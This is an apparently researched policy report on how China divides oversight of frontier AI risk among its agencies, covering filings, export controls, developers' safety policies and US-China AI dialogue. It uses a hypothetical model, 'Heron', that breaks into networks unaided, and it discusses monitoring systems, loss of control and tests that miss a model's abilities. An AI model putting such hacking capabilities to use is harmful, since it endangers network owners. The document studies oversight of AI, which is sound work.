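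Chen's proposals went beyond the problems he had identified. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he wanted closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, and a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning. He also wanted faster work on laws that would cover AI from research to use. A law that covered research could apply to the internal models that the filing leaves out.

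The platform resembles something Xi had already asked for. In a speech on 17 July, he called for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control (Xinhua, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控*, 2026). The NDRC repeated much of this wording the same month, so two powerful bodies have publicly taken up the same instruction.

Chen's essay is good evidence that the MSS wants a part in AI oversight, but weak evidence that it wants to lead. The essay appeared in the CAC's magazine, an unlikely choice for a minister who wanted to push the CAC aside. Chen may also have been repeating Xi's policy, as ministers do. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the opening, where Chen begins with Xi's own statements on AI and presents the control system as a way to carry them out.

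### The police and graded protection

The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), which runs the police, has an open system for inspecting companies, which the MSS lacks. Its Cybersecurity Protection Bureau supervises corporate networks under "graded protection". Operators grade their networks from one to five according to the harm that damage or a break-in would cause. The lowest grades cover harm to particular people or organizations, and the highest cover very serious harm to national security. Operators must register networks graded two or higher with the police and have an accredited assessor regularly test those graded three or higher.

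This system would be useful for frontier models because it covers a company's internal networks, whether or not the public can use them, and imposes stricter duties on higher-grade networks. The police could, for instance, insist that developers keep the weights of their most capable models on high-grade networks, which would make the weights harder to steal.

But the grade measures the harm an attacker could do by damaging the network, not the harm a model running on it could do to others. A model capable of breaking into banks could therefore run on a network with a modest grade and meet every requirement.

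The police have recently become more outspoken about AI. In December 2026 the bureau warned companies that the CAC's filing is an entry procedure and does not prove that a service is safe, according to Yicai's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全 需要我们共同维护* (2026). A company that builds an app on someone else's model must complete its own registration and safety assessment, even if that model has a filing. The bureau also told companies to recognize and block high-risk requests and to fix both ordinary and AI-specific security flaws.

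This gives the police a role after the CAC has cleared a service. They could plausibly enforce frontier rules, since they have inspectors across the country and experience checking whether companies do what they promised. However, the bureau's advice doesn't cover measuring a model's capabilities.

### A model that can break into networks

A hypothetical case shows how these powers would fit together. Suppose a Chinese developer is ten days from releasing a model called Heron. Its engineers give Heron software tools and a practice copy of a corporate network. Without help, Heron finds a previously unknown flaw in the firewall, takes over an administrator's account and copies a database. The engineers test it on four more networks, and it gets into three. The company had planned to launch a Heron chatbot in China and upload the model's weights to a foreign website on the same day.

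At first, only the company would know that its model had a dangerous capability. No published AI rule clearly requires developers to report one that has not yet harmed anyone. The CAC's provincial office might question the chatbot without discovering the capability, because the office mostly asks about content.

Officials might first hear of Heron through rules unrelated to AI. Since 2021, makers of network products have had to report flaws in their own products to MIIT within two days. If Heron's developer also sold the firewall, MIIT would learn of the flaw, though perhaps not that Heron had found it. If another company made the firewall, the rules would encourage the developer to report the flaw but not require it. A cautious executive might also call a contact at the CAC or CAICT, since a later attack traced to Heron could ruin the company. The MSS might also find out through its own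 methods.

Testing Heron properly would take an isolated network, a copy of the model without safeguards, and people who understand attacks. The Shanghai laboratory has realistic hacking scenarios, but the developer would be handing an unreleased model to a competitor. CAICT has better contacts with companies than with hackers. CNCERT and the MSS would probably be the best choices for this risk, though neither would be an obvious choice if Heron's danger were in biology. Ten days is very little time, so somebody would have to ask the company to wait before knowing whether the engineers were right.

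Whether anyone could stop Heron depends on what the company wants to do with it:

| Use of Heron | Who could stop it | Limit of that power |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot in China | The CAC, by not accepting the filing or by suspending the service | The current tests would probably not reveal the problem |
| Weights on a foreign website | Perhaps the Ministry of Commerce, through export controls | It would first have to decide that the controls cover the model |
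| Internal use by the company | No agency with a clear published power | The police could inspect the network's security, but that is a different matter |

In practice, the company would probably comply with a request made by telephone. Chinese regulators often summon executives for talks, and a developer that needs the CAC's acceptance for its next chatbot has good reason to cooperate. The lack of legal power therefore matters less in China than it would in the United States.

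Informal power works only if someone decides to use it. An official who delays a leading Chinese model because of a few days of tests will annoy the industry ministry and the economic planners, and will look foolish if the tests were wrong, while one who waits can say that no rule required action. Giving a named institution responsibility for evaluating frontier risk and a duty to respond to the results would change those incentives, even if its legal powers stayed the same.

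Heron's case favours the CAC, which has the most influence over the developer, and the security services, which are best placed to test for this one danger. Neither helps much unless the company has to tell someone, so a duty to report would probably help more at first than a new laboratory.

### The AI law

A national AI law could create that duty and name the agency that receives the reports, but China does not have one yet. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that officials at an NDRC press conference on 3 November 2026 promised to speed up work on a basic and comprehensive AI law.

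According to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports, Wang said the legislation would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. The government also plans safety standards for every stage from development to deployment, and will update rules that become outdated. The digest lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba as companies the rules would probably affect. It gives no timetable and doesn't name an agency to enforce the standards.

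Standards for the development stage could require a developer to test Heron long before anyone uploads it. They would also favour the CAC, because TC260 would probably write many of them. But the NDRC announced the plan, and a body that coordinates the drafting of a law has a chance to protect its own position in the text.

Earlier legislation is a reasonable guide to how an AI law might divide oversight. The Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law all give the CAC a coordinating role and leave other departments to supervise within their own duties. Drafters of an AI law could copy this arrangement with little argument. It would settle who coordinates the departments, but it might not settle who tests a model or who can forbid the publication of its weights.

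The promise of faster work also calls for some caution, because the State Council put an AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but did not send a draft to parliament in either year. The government may again find it easier to issue separate rules as problems appear.

### What the scholars would create

Legal scholars have proposed bolder changes than officials have. In August 2023, a group led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, published a model law, available in English as DigiChina's *Translation: Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0* (2023). It would create a national AI office to oversee the technology and a government "negative list" of higher-risk AI that companies would need a permit to develop or provide.

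This would come close to giving frontier risk a proper owner, because a single office would have authority starting at development. If the list included models that can hack without help, Heron's developer would have needed permission before building the model.

Developers often learn what a general-purpose model can do only after they have trained it. Heron's engineers, for example, may have set out to build a better programming assistant. A list would therefore work better if it defined models partly by something measurable in advance, such as the computing power used in training, and required another check after training. The office would need its own testers for that check, or the right to use other people's.

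Another group of scholars, led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published a draft in March 2024. It sets special duties for "critical AI", which includes foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters or use. These duties would suit frontier models better than the current filing does. The draft refers to a national AI authority but does not specify which body that would be.

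Neither draft binds the government, but the first shows that a state research institution could openly propose a single AI office and that some Chinese lawyers consider the present division of duties inadequate. In their reported plans of November 2026, however, the officials mentioned laws and standards but not a new office.

### Making developers write their own limits

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues want Chinese developers to make commitments in advance, which would require less new bureaucracy. Each company would write a frontier safety policy stating which dangerous capabilities it will test for, which results it would consider too high, and how it will respond to them. A regulator could then require all frontier developers to have a policy and check whether they follow it.

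For Heron, the policy might bar the release of any model that can break into a realistic network unaided until outside experts have examined it. The engineers would then know what to do on the day of the test, and nobody would have to set a threshold in the ten days before release. The policy could also name the official body to notify.

Chinese developers could build on the AI Industry Alliance's safety commitments and use the Shanghai laboratory's yellow and red lines as a template. The proposal also suits a state with few specialist testers, because the companies do most of the technical work.

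The flaw in letting companies set their own risk thresholds is that a company behind its competitors would be tempted to set them high. A regulator could require minimum thresholds, but would need enough expertise to choose them. It would also need to rerun some of the tests, because a model can pass if its developer doesn't try very hard to bring out its abilities.

Companies might also adopt safety policies without following them. In its December warning, the police bureau complained that companies buy security equipment they do not use and announce rules they do not follow, which it called the most common false appearance of compliance. It added that if a company cannot prove it carried out a rule, the rule could be used against it as evidence of poor management. Applying that approach to frontier safety policies would let inspectors enforce companies' voluntary promises.

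Such policies would make it easier to settle which institution owns frontier risk evaluation, though they would not settle it alone. Instead of testing every frontier model, the owner would collect the policies, check the results and intervene when a company broke its commitments. The CAC could do that sooner than it could build a full testing institute. MIIT could do it too and has closer ties to the companies, but it would be enforcing limits on products it is supposed to promote.

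### Five outcomes, from most to least likely

The odds below are rough judgements about which arrangement will be in place at the end of 2028. "Lead" means an agency is publicly responsible for frontier evaluation, even if others run many of the tests.

| Outcome | Rough odds |
|---|---|
| The CAC leads and borrows testers from other bodies | 45% |
| No agency clearly leads | 30% |
| A new or consolidated agency leads | 10% |
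| The security services lead | 10% |
| MIIT, the NDRC or MOST leads | 5% |

The CAC is the most likely owner because it could begin without a new law, by adding capability tests to the filing process for public chatbots. It also has the standards committee, TC260, as well as regular contact with developers and access to Cai. Most plausibly, TC260 would specify the tests, the Shanghai laboratory and CAICT would run many of them, and the security services would handle the most sensitive work on hacking. The CAC's odds are still below half because it has had these advantages for years and has not yet used them for this purpose.

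The current arrangement, in which no institution leads, could easily last because it lets every body with a share of AI policy keep that share. An AI law that copied the formula of earlier laws would preserve it. The main pressure for change is how quickly models are improving. A vague division of labour is tolerable while dangerous models are rare and foreign, but much less so once several Chinese companies have a model like Heron.

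A new agency would probably be the best solution on technical grounds. The Asia Society thinks talks with Washington could push China to concentrate its testing in a few empowered members of CnAISDA, and calls this desirable. Beijing can create new agencies, as it did with the National Data Administration, which opened about seven months after the leadership announced it. According to Sheehan, its first head came from the CAC, perhaps as a compromise because the CAC had lost some of its duties. But a frontier evaluator ranked as low as the data agency could still have to ask the CAC to stop a model, even if it tested models well.

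The security services would become much more likely to lead frontier risk evaluation after a serious cyberattack involving AI. They might also take over the hacking tests in secret, whichever agency is publicly in charge, and outsiders could wrongly conclude that no testing was happening. They are less suited to running all frontier risk evaluation, because researchers would find it harder to discuss their methods, developers might fear that the state wanted their models for its own operations, and neither ministry has shown much interest in biology or loss of control.

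Of the remaining three, MIIT has the best chance of owning frontier risk evaluation, since it already leads on AI ethics review and has institutes that test models. The CAC would have to give way on pre-release testing, though, which is its strongest area. The NDRC is more likely to assign the role than to take it on, and another ministry has already taken over the AI rules that MOST helped to start.

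## How does Beijing weigh promotion of AI against safety?

Whichever agency tests frontier models will answer to leaders who also want Chinese AI to spread quickly. Their official policy is to "coordinate development and security [*anquan*]" (统筹发展和安全). Tech Policy Press traces the formula to 2014, when Xi set out his view of national security, in which development is the foundation of security and security is the condition for development.

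Under the formula, officials must pursue both goals, but it doesn't specify which should give way when they conflict. The two goals also overlap. In a December 2024 essay on AI and national security, which Concordia AI summarized, a scholar at a think tank close to the security services rejected developing first and governing later. But he or she also listed developing AI more slowly than other countries as a security risk, alongside cyberattacks and deepfakes. An official who rushes a model to market can therefore claim to be serving security as well as development.

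Ding Xuexiang gave the best-known illustration of the formula at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, when he compared AI to a car on a motorway. If the driver doesn't trust the brakes, he said, "you can't step on the accelerator with confidence". He also called unchecked international competition in AI a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. Concordia AI notes that Chinese officials rarely use this term for specific risks, and that its use in finance has tended to accompany concrete government action.

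Ding's driving comparison makes safety sound useful to people who care mainly about speed, which is probably why he chose it. But it leaves out the hard case, in which the driver has to stop and let a competitor pass. It also has only one driver, whereas several Chinese agencies share control of AI.

### From the crackdown to AI Plus

The balance between promotion and safety has shifted several times since 2020. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale two days before its planned listing. In April 2021 they fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power, and in 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) fined DiDi. Although the campaign was about monopoly, financial risk and data rather than AI, it showed that the leadership would accept large losses at China's most successful technology companies once it regarded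 them as a threat.

By early 2023 the economy was weak and ChatGPT had shown how far behind China was in AI, so regulators loosened their draft rules on generative AI between April and July. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer of a language model could promise, and made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data. The final Interim Measures require only that companies take effective measures to improve the accuracy of both. They also dropped the draft's specific fines and narrowed the security assessment. Tech Policy Press quotes a principle in the final text that puts equal emphasis on development and security.

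Part of this loosening was the repair of unworkable rules. The CAC also kept the ban on politically forbidden content, the part that mattered most to the Party. The loosening therefore shows that growth could outweigh accuracy and paperwork, but it does not show that growth could outweigh political control.

The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 gave the leadership more reason to promote AI. The Carnegie Endowment found that China then increasingly treated AI as a source of growth, while discussing catastrophic risks more concretely. In February, a revised national emergency plan listed AI safety among the risks that officials should monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies.

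On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* reports that Xi called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software, and promised help through taxes, government purchasing and finance. He also said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", a phrase the government had not used about AI before. He asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies.

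The official summary of the session included one of the most specific references to safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document up to then. But it did not mention generative AI or any other particular kind, and the guest lecturer was a computer vision expert who had rarely discussed large models. The session put safety on the leadership's agenda, but Xi discussed promoting AI in much more detail. Four days later he visited a centre for AI start-ups in Shanghai.

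The State Council issued its AI Plus plan in August 2025. The plan aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. It calls for more than 70% of the relevant users to adopt smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. It also lists eight kinds of support, including computing power, data and open-source software. Safety is the eighth. Its goals include reducing hallucinations and discrimination, but it has no numerical target.

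Leaders have since said more about severe risks. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi made his first known reference to loss of control as a danger specific to AI, according to Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS in DigiChina's forum on the speech. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group observed in the same forum that leaders' speeches used to leave safety until the end. She thinks officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and take it more seriously now that those models are near the frontier. If she is right, Beijing has become more interested in safety because its promotion of AI has succeeded.

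### Why Beijing refused to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development, which he wrote would require cooperation with China. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also used the essay to ask Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad.

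Two days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that the state-run Global Times also dismissed the essay. In the same few days, China's minister of state security published his own warning about AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) covers this warning alongside Beijing's response to the essay.

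They are easier to reconcile than they look. Amodei wanted China to help slow AI down while the United States kept its lead, and hardly any Chinese government would have agreed to that. The refusal therefore reveals little about whether Beijing would accept a slowdown on equal terms. Washington did not want one either. Before Xi's visit that month, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*

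Still, the episode shows the limit of Ding's comparison of AI safety to brakes. Chinese leaders present safety measures as a reason to develop AI faster with confidence, and they have not publicly proposed a slowdown of their own.

### Two jobs in one ministry

MIIT has to weigh promotion against safety itself, because it promotes the AI industry, leads on AI ethics review and owns institutes that test models. Suppose its institute CAICT found that Heron, the hypothetical model that can break into networks, needed three more months of work before release. If MIIT delayed the release, it would immediately see a missed launch, complaints from the company and perhaps lost business in a high-tech zone that it oversees. The benefit would be preventing an attack, but MIIT could not show that the attack would otherwise have happened.

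CAICT's testers know that their ministry, MIIT, is meant to promote industry. If they found a safety problem, they might recommend a warning label instead of a delay, or choose an easier test next time, without anyone at MIIT having to suppress the finding. This kind of pressure leaves little evidence, so outsiders can examine only what the ministry publishes.

In the final version of its ethics measures, MIIT required more organizations to set up committees but dropped the question about misuse. The answer to that question might have given someone a reason to stop a project.

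The safety commitments that 17 companies signed in December 2024 have a similar weakness. According to Concordia AI, they put less emphasis on thresholds for critical risks than the international commitments made in Seoul. Signatories promised to fund safety teams, test their models by trying to make them fail, and accept outside oversight. CAICT, an institute under MIIT, asked for details of their teams and test data by the following March. That was more follow-up than voluntary promises usually get, but CAICT was collecting good practice rather than deciding when a company should stop.

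Having the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) both promote AI and oversee its safety has some advantages. MIIT knows what developers can realistically do, and developers may tell it things they would hide from the police. A regulator with no stake in the industry could also block useful models out of ignorance.

The NDRC rarely deals with individual models, so it weighs promotion against safety in plans and budgets. It coordinates AI Plus, which has adoption targets that local officials can measure their progress against. Its March 2025 annual work report was the first to mention integrating safety and ethics into AI research and applications.

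A safety target would make Beijing's priorities less lopsided towards promoting AI. The NDRC could, for example, require outside testers to examine every frontier model before release, and publish the share of models that met the requirement. Chinese officials are used to working towards numerical targets, so even a crude one would make safety part of the system that rewards them.

### The case for open weights, and against

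Promoting AI and keeping it safe conflict most sharply over open-weight models. The government has encouraged open-source software since its 2021 five-year plan, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. Since then, openness has become central to China's AI strategy for commercial and political reasons.

A Chinese developer has too few advanced chips to train its next model and also serve every user who wants the current one. If it publishes the weights, other people can run the model on their own chips. The company gains publicity and perhaps investors, as DeepSeek did. According to Tech Policy Press, cheap Chinese models also undercut the expensive ones that American companies depend on.

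The Chinese state values open models partly as insurance against American export bans. They also create demand for Chinese AI chips and bring Chinese technical standards to developing countries, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told DigiChina that open models offer a unique chance to make the world depend on Chinese technology. An analyst on the Trivium China Podcast said that people in China had hoped for an alternative to American technology like this for 15 years.

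Openness can also be defended on safety grounds, because more people can study an open model and organizations with little money can use it to find flaws in their own software. This argument is strongest for old systems that nobody else is checking.

The main safety objection to open release is that nobody can recall published weights. Other objections are commercial. Technicians at Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, told The Strategist that their research team favoured open release while the marketing team wanted the income from a closed model. The marketing team's argument will strengthen as training becomes more expensive.

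*China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that by July 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was close enough to the frontier that analysts thought the rules might soon change. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* described closed-door talks since June about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, and participants included the NDRC, Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

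### What the October export controls cover

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. The announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Ministry of Commerce, 2026), includes 23 AI technologies covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering immediately and must continue until the final list takes effect.

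In answers published the same day, the commerce ministry's spokesperson explained how the controls would treat different ways of taking a model abroad.

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Exports technology for AI-driven generation of malicious code | Banned |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Needs an export licence |
| Installs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
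| Publishes restricted AI technology as open source | Qualifies for an automatic licence |
| Offers a model abroad through an API, website or app | Not covered |
| Shares technology that is already public | Not covered |

The controls do not cover weights that are already public. A new open release of a restricted model would count as an export, but the spokesperson said that automatic licences would let such exports go ahead almost as soon as companies report them. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) quotes an account linked to state television as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the interim registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October.

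They needed at most six days. The registration form mainly covers who is exporting what, to whom, for what use and at what price. The ministry's description of the form does not mention test results. The form also fits open release poorly, because a free download has no particular recipient or destination.

Under the draft, if a dangerous model such as Heron counted as restricted technology, its developer would need an ordinary licence to install it for one foreign bank but could get an automatic licence to publish it for everybody. This makes sense if the aim is to win users and keep commercial know-how from particular buyers, but it is the wrong way round for limiting hacking, because the stricter requirement applies to the release that reaches fewer people.

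The outright ban might still apply to Heron. The draft bans technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restricts technology that helps find vulnerabilities. A general-purpose model can do both without being designed for either, and the spokesperson did not say how officials would classify it. The ban would be the strongest power any Chinese agency has over published weights if officials applied it to the most capable models, but it would hardly affect frontier models if they reserved it for specialized hacking tools.

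The ministries had both safety and industrial motives. Their spokesperson made a real safety argument, saying that malicious-code technology could be used against critical infrastructure or fall into the hands of non-state groups, and that AI must stay under human control. But the same draft covers solar panel manufacturing and gene therapy, where protecting China's industrial lead is at least part of the purpose. The ministries also promised to remove technologies from the list when they are no longer advanced, although an outdated model may still be able to help a criminal after it has lost its commercial value.

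For the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), export controls could matter more than its other work on AI safety. Under existing regulations, the commerce ministry and MOST together review applications to export restricted technology. MOST could use that review to demand tests of dangerous capabilities, at least for exports that need an ordinary licence, though it would have to borrow testers. Most open models would get automatic licences, so MOST could not demand tests of them.

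Concordia AI headlined its October brief on the controls "not the end of open weight". The Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argued that Beijing was not shutting off the outflow of models, but was making clear that it could. Both readings fit the text of the controls. Officials chose an option close to the lightest of those they had reportedly discussed since June, but it comes with a registration system that they could later make stricter.

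### What developers do on their own

Chinese companies have begun to limit some of their own releases. On 14 August 2026 Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, said it would hold back the weights of its new model GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu tested the model with selected security partners during that time, then published the weights.

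Two weeks gave the partners a chance to find and repair some flaws before attackers had the model, but did not reduce what the model could do afterwards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organizations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking abilities. A company cannot enforce such a limit once it publishes a model's weights.

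Moonshot tried to make the model itself less dangerous. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, it said it had removed data related to cyberattacks from the training material and simulated practice tasks but kept general coding skills. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company does not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

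Leaving hacking data out of training should last longer than teaching a model to refuse, because a user cannot unlock knowledge the model never acquired. A skilled attacker could still train the model on hacking data, and a good programmer already knows much of what a hacker needs. Moonshot's announcement came eight days after the draft export controls, but the company must have changed the training earlier. It may have anticipated the new rules, since officials had been talking to developers for months, or wanted to reassure foreign customers.

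DeepSeek made the most extensive written commitments. On 3 December it published a summary of its policy on systemic risk (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek will test every model it plans to publish with its online service's protective filters turned off, because those filters are not included with the weights. This is the right way to test an open model, and the CAC's filing does not require it.

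For each risk, DeepSeek compares the new model with existing ones. A model weaker than the best open-weight model is in tier L1, and the company may publish it after ordinary safety checks. A model that matches or beats the best open-weight model, but not the best closed one, is in L2. It needs stricter safeguards, an analysis of how close it comes to the company's red lines, and approval from an internal ethics committee. A model that matches the best closed ones is in L3, and DeepSeek may publish its weights only if tests show that it is sufficiently far below the red line.

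The weakness of this system is that its baseline changes as new models are released. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 70 is in L2. If Moonshot then publishes an open model that scores 75, the DeepSeek model drops to L1, although it is just as dangerous as before. There is some logic to this, since attackers could already use Moonshot's model. But if every company followed the rule, each release would make the next one easier, and models could approach a dangerous level without any one company making a large advance. Moonshot's promise not to extend the frontier has the same problem.

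DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, as China's ethics review rules require. They come from management, security, legal, product and other teams, and the company invites outside experts when it thinks they are needed. Most of the people who decide whether to hold back a model will therefore be colleagues of those who built it.

A week earlier, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) had shown how outsiders could help. DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation and paid a fee agreed in advance, regardless of the results. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the findings, which DeepSeek could not revise or veto. A regulator could copy these terms. However, the "0813" in the model's name suggests a version from 13 August, so the results probably came too late to affect its release.

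Beijing should not get all the credit for this. DeepSeek's four risks nearly match those listed for assessment in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and "systemic risk" is the European legal term. DeepSeek may have written the policy partly for European regulators and customers. Even so, standards have changed quickly. In April 2025 Alibaba published a detailed account of its safety work that focused on complying with Chinese rules and did not discuss catastrophic risks.

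### Does promotion always win?

This record could mean that Beijing favors promotion whenever it conflicts with safety. The CAC softened its generative AI rules within three months, AI Plus set targets for adoption but not for safety, and the export controls are most lenient toward open models. Zhipu's warning about GLM-5.3 delayed the release of the weights by only two weeks. On this view, leaders talk about human control because doing so requires no sacrifice and appeals to foreign audiences.

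On the other reading, Beijing leaves a technology alone until leaders see a threat, and then acts fast. The crackdown on technology companies is the main evidence. Agencies also issued warnings and guidelines within months of the agent OpenClaw's spread, and the export registration took effect the day the ministries announced it. On this view, Beijing treats frontier models lightly because no Chinese model has yet caused a disaster.

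The two readings lead to different predictions:

| Event | If promotion always wins | If control follows a visible threat |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese lab trains a model like Heron | It publishes the weights after a short delay | Officials ask it to wait, if someone convinces them in time |
| Attackers use a Chinese open model to damage a foreign hospital | Beijing blames the attackers and keeps automatic licences | Beijing may tighten licences, more slowly than after an attack at home |
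| Attackers use one to damage Chinese banks | Agencies punish the attackers and tell banks to improve their defences | Agencies restrict the strongest open models within weeks |
| A laboratory finds that a model could help make a pathogen | The developer adds filters to its online service | Little changes until senior leaders accept the finding |

The second reading fits the evidence better, because the first cannot explain why the leadership did so much damage to Alibaba and DiDi. But supporters of the second reading can explain any inaction by saying that leaders have not yet seen the threat, so it needs a test that could prove it wrong. It would be wrong if a Chinese open model plainly contributed to a major attack inside China and the strongest models still received automatic licences six months later.

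The Party has moved fastest against dangers to its political control, the financial system and data, which its officials know how to recognize. They are less familiar with biological misuse and loss of control over AI systems, and the first convincing evidence of these dangers may come from a laboratory instead of a public incident. If Beijing restricted models only after an attack, it would be too late to recall weights that people had already downloaded.

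## What does this mean for international coordination?

A foreign government worried about a Chinese model has to find someone in Beijing to talk to. China has sent a different lead negotiator to almost every major meeting on AI safety, and none of them ran the agency that tests chatbots before release. Chinese leaders can endorse principles, and Chinese scientists can compare tests with foreign ones. Agreements that combine political commitments with technical testing are harder, because they need a Chinese body that can test a model, act on the result and account for both to foreign counterparts.

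### Who has spoken for Beijing

| Meeting | Who led for China | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Britain, November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister at MOST | He used to be an AI scientist |
| US-China AI dialogue, Geneva, May 2024 | The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania | The talks were with Washington |
| AI summit, Paris, February 2025 | Zhang Guoqing, the vice-premier who oversees MIIT | China had an early invitation at leader level |
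| Economic and trade talks, New York, September 2026 | He Lifeng, the vice-premier for trade with the United States | AI was an item in a trade negotiation |

The host's invitation partly determined whom China sent to each summit. According to Sheehan, Chinese leaders believed that Britain invited them at the last minute, whereas the Paris invitation came early and was addressed to the top leadership. He thinks the choice of Zhang may also reflect a change in the summits' focus. Zhang's presence in Paris is therefore weak evidence that MIIT had taken over AI safety from MOST.

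China sent its broadest delegation to the Geneva talks with the United States. It included the foreign ministry, MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission. The American delegation came from the National Security Council, the State Department and, as far as Sheehan knows, only one other agency, the Commerce Department. The CAC, China's AI regulator, therefore took part, but a regional department of the foreign ministry was in charge, and the ministry cannot give orders to the other Chinese bodies.

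The foreign ministry's Department of Arms Control is more suitable. It coordinates the ministry's work on AI, and its head has the title "coordinator for AI affairs". Sheehan would consider it an improvement if this department led future talks. The Asia Society adds that which department each government puts in charge of the dialogue will show how that government thinks about the problem. An arms control department would probably treat AI as a weapon to limit, while a trade team would probably treat it as another issue to bargain over.

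### Why the people who talk can't decide

Sheehan finds the same tension throughout the Chinese system. The officials best placed to deal with Americans often have little power, while powerful officials often lack both the experience and the inclination to deal with foreigners.

Part of the reason is that China has by convention mostly used state bodies for diplomacy, while the Party makes the important decisions. The foreign policy commission's presence in Geneva was a small departure from this convention, and Sheehan hopes other Party commissions will follow.

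The CAC probably also has little incentive to discuss its AI tests with Americans. It had a lot of contact with American technology companies in the early 2010s, when those companies still hoped to enter the Chinese market, and it hosts the World Internet Conference, but its main job is to control content at home. A CAC official who explains the filing tests to an American delegation takes a political risk for little benefit, especially since the CAC keeps its own test questions secret.

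He Lifeng comes closest to having both contacts and power, since he sits on the Politburo and regularly negotiates with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Before the September talks, Sheehan had named him as Bessent's most logical counterpart. But his authority covers trade and finance. If Bessent asked him to have a dangerous model tested, he would need help from the CAC, which answers to Cai Qi, or from MIIT, which answers to Zhang. He could also take the request to Xi, but while that would be valuable in an emergency, it would be too slow for routine work.

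### From Beijing to Washington

The Geneva dialogue had never had a second round when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). In June the Asia Society noted that Washington had not yet issued a matching statement.

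Bessent described a fairly narrow aim of agreeing on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Fudan University's analysts observed that this shifted the conversation from what the two states might do to each other to a threat they share. This aim should also be easier for China's divided bureaucracy to accept, since no ministry has an interest in defending terrorists or criminal hackers.

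Economic officials continued to handle the AI dialogue. Liao Min, a vice-minister of finance, had reportedly helped to set it up, although his ministry has little to do with AI policy. A few days before the next round of trade talks, Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo 2026, in *Scoop*). On 20 September, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met He Lifeng in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) was mostly about trade, with one sentence on AI at the end.

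Xi then went to Washington. The White House fact sheet on the visit, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about incidents. The dialogue's next exchange would take place by November.

China's commerce and foreign ministries described the AI dialogue with the United States differently. On 24 September the commerce ministry's spokesperson, He Yadong, called the New York conversation the first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, Yicai reported. On 28 September the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called it an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The White House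 had said both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Guo did not use it.

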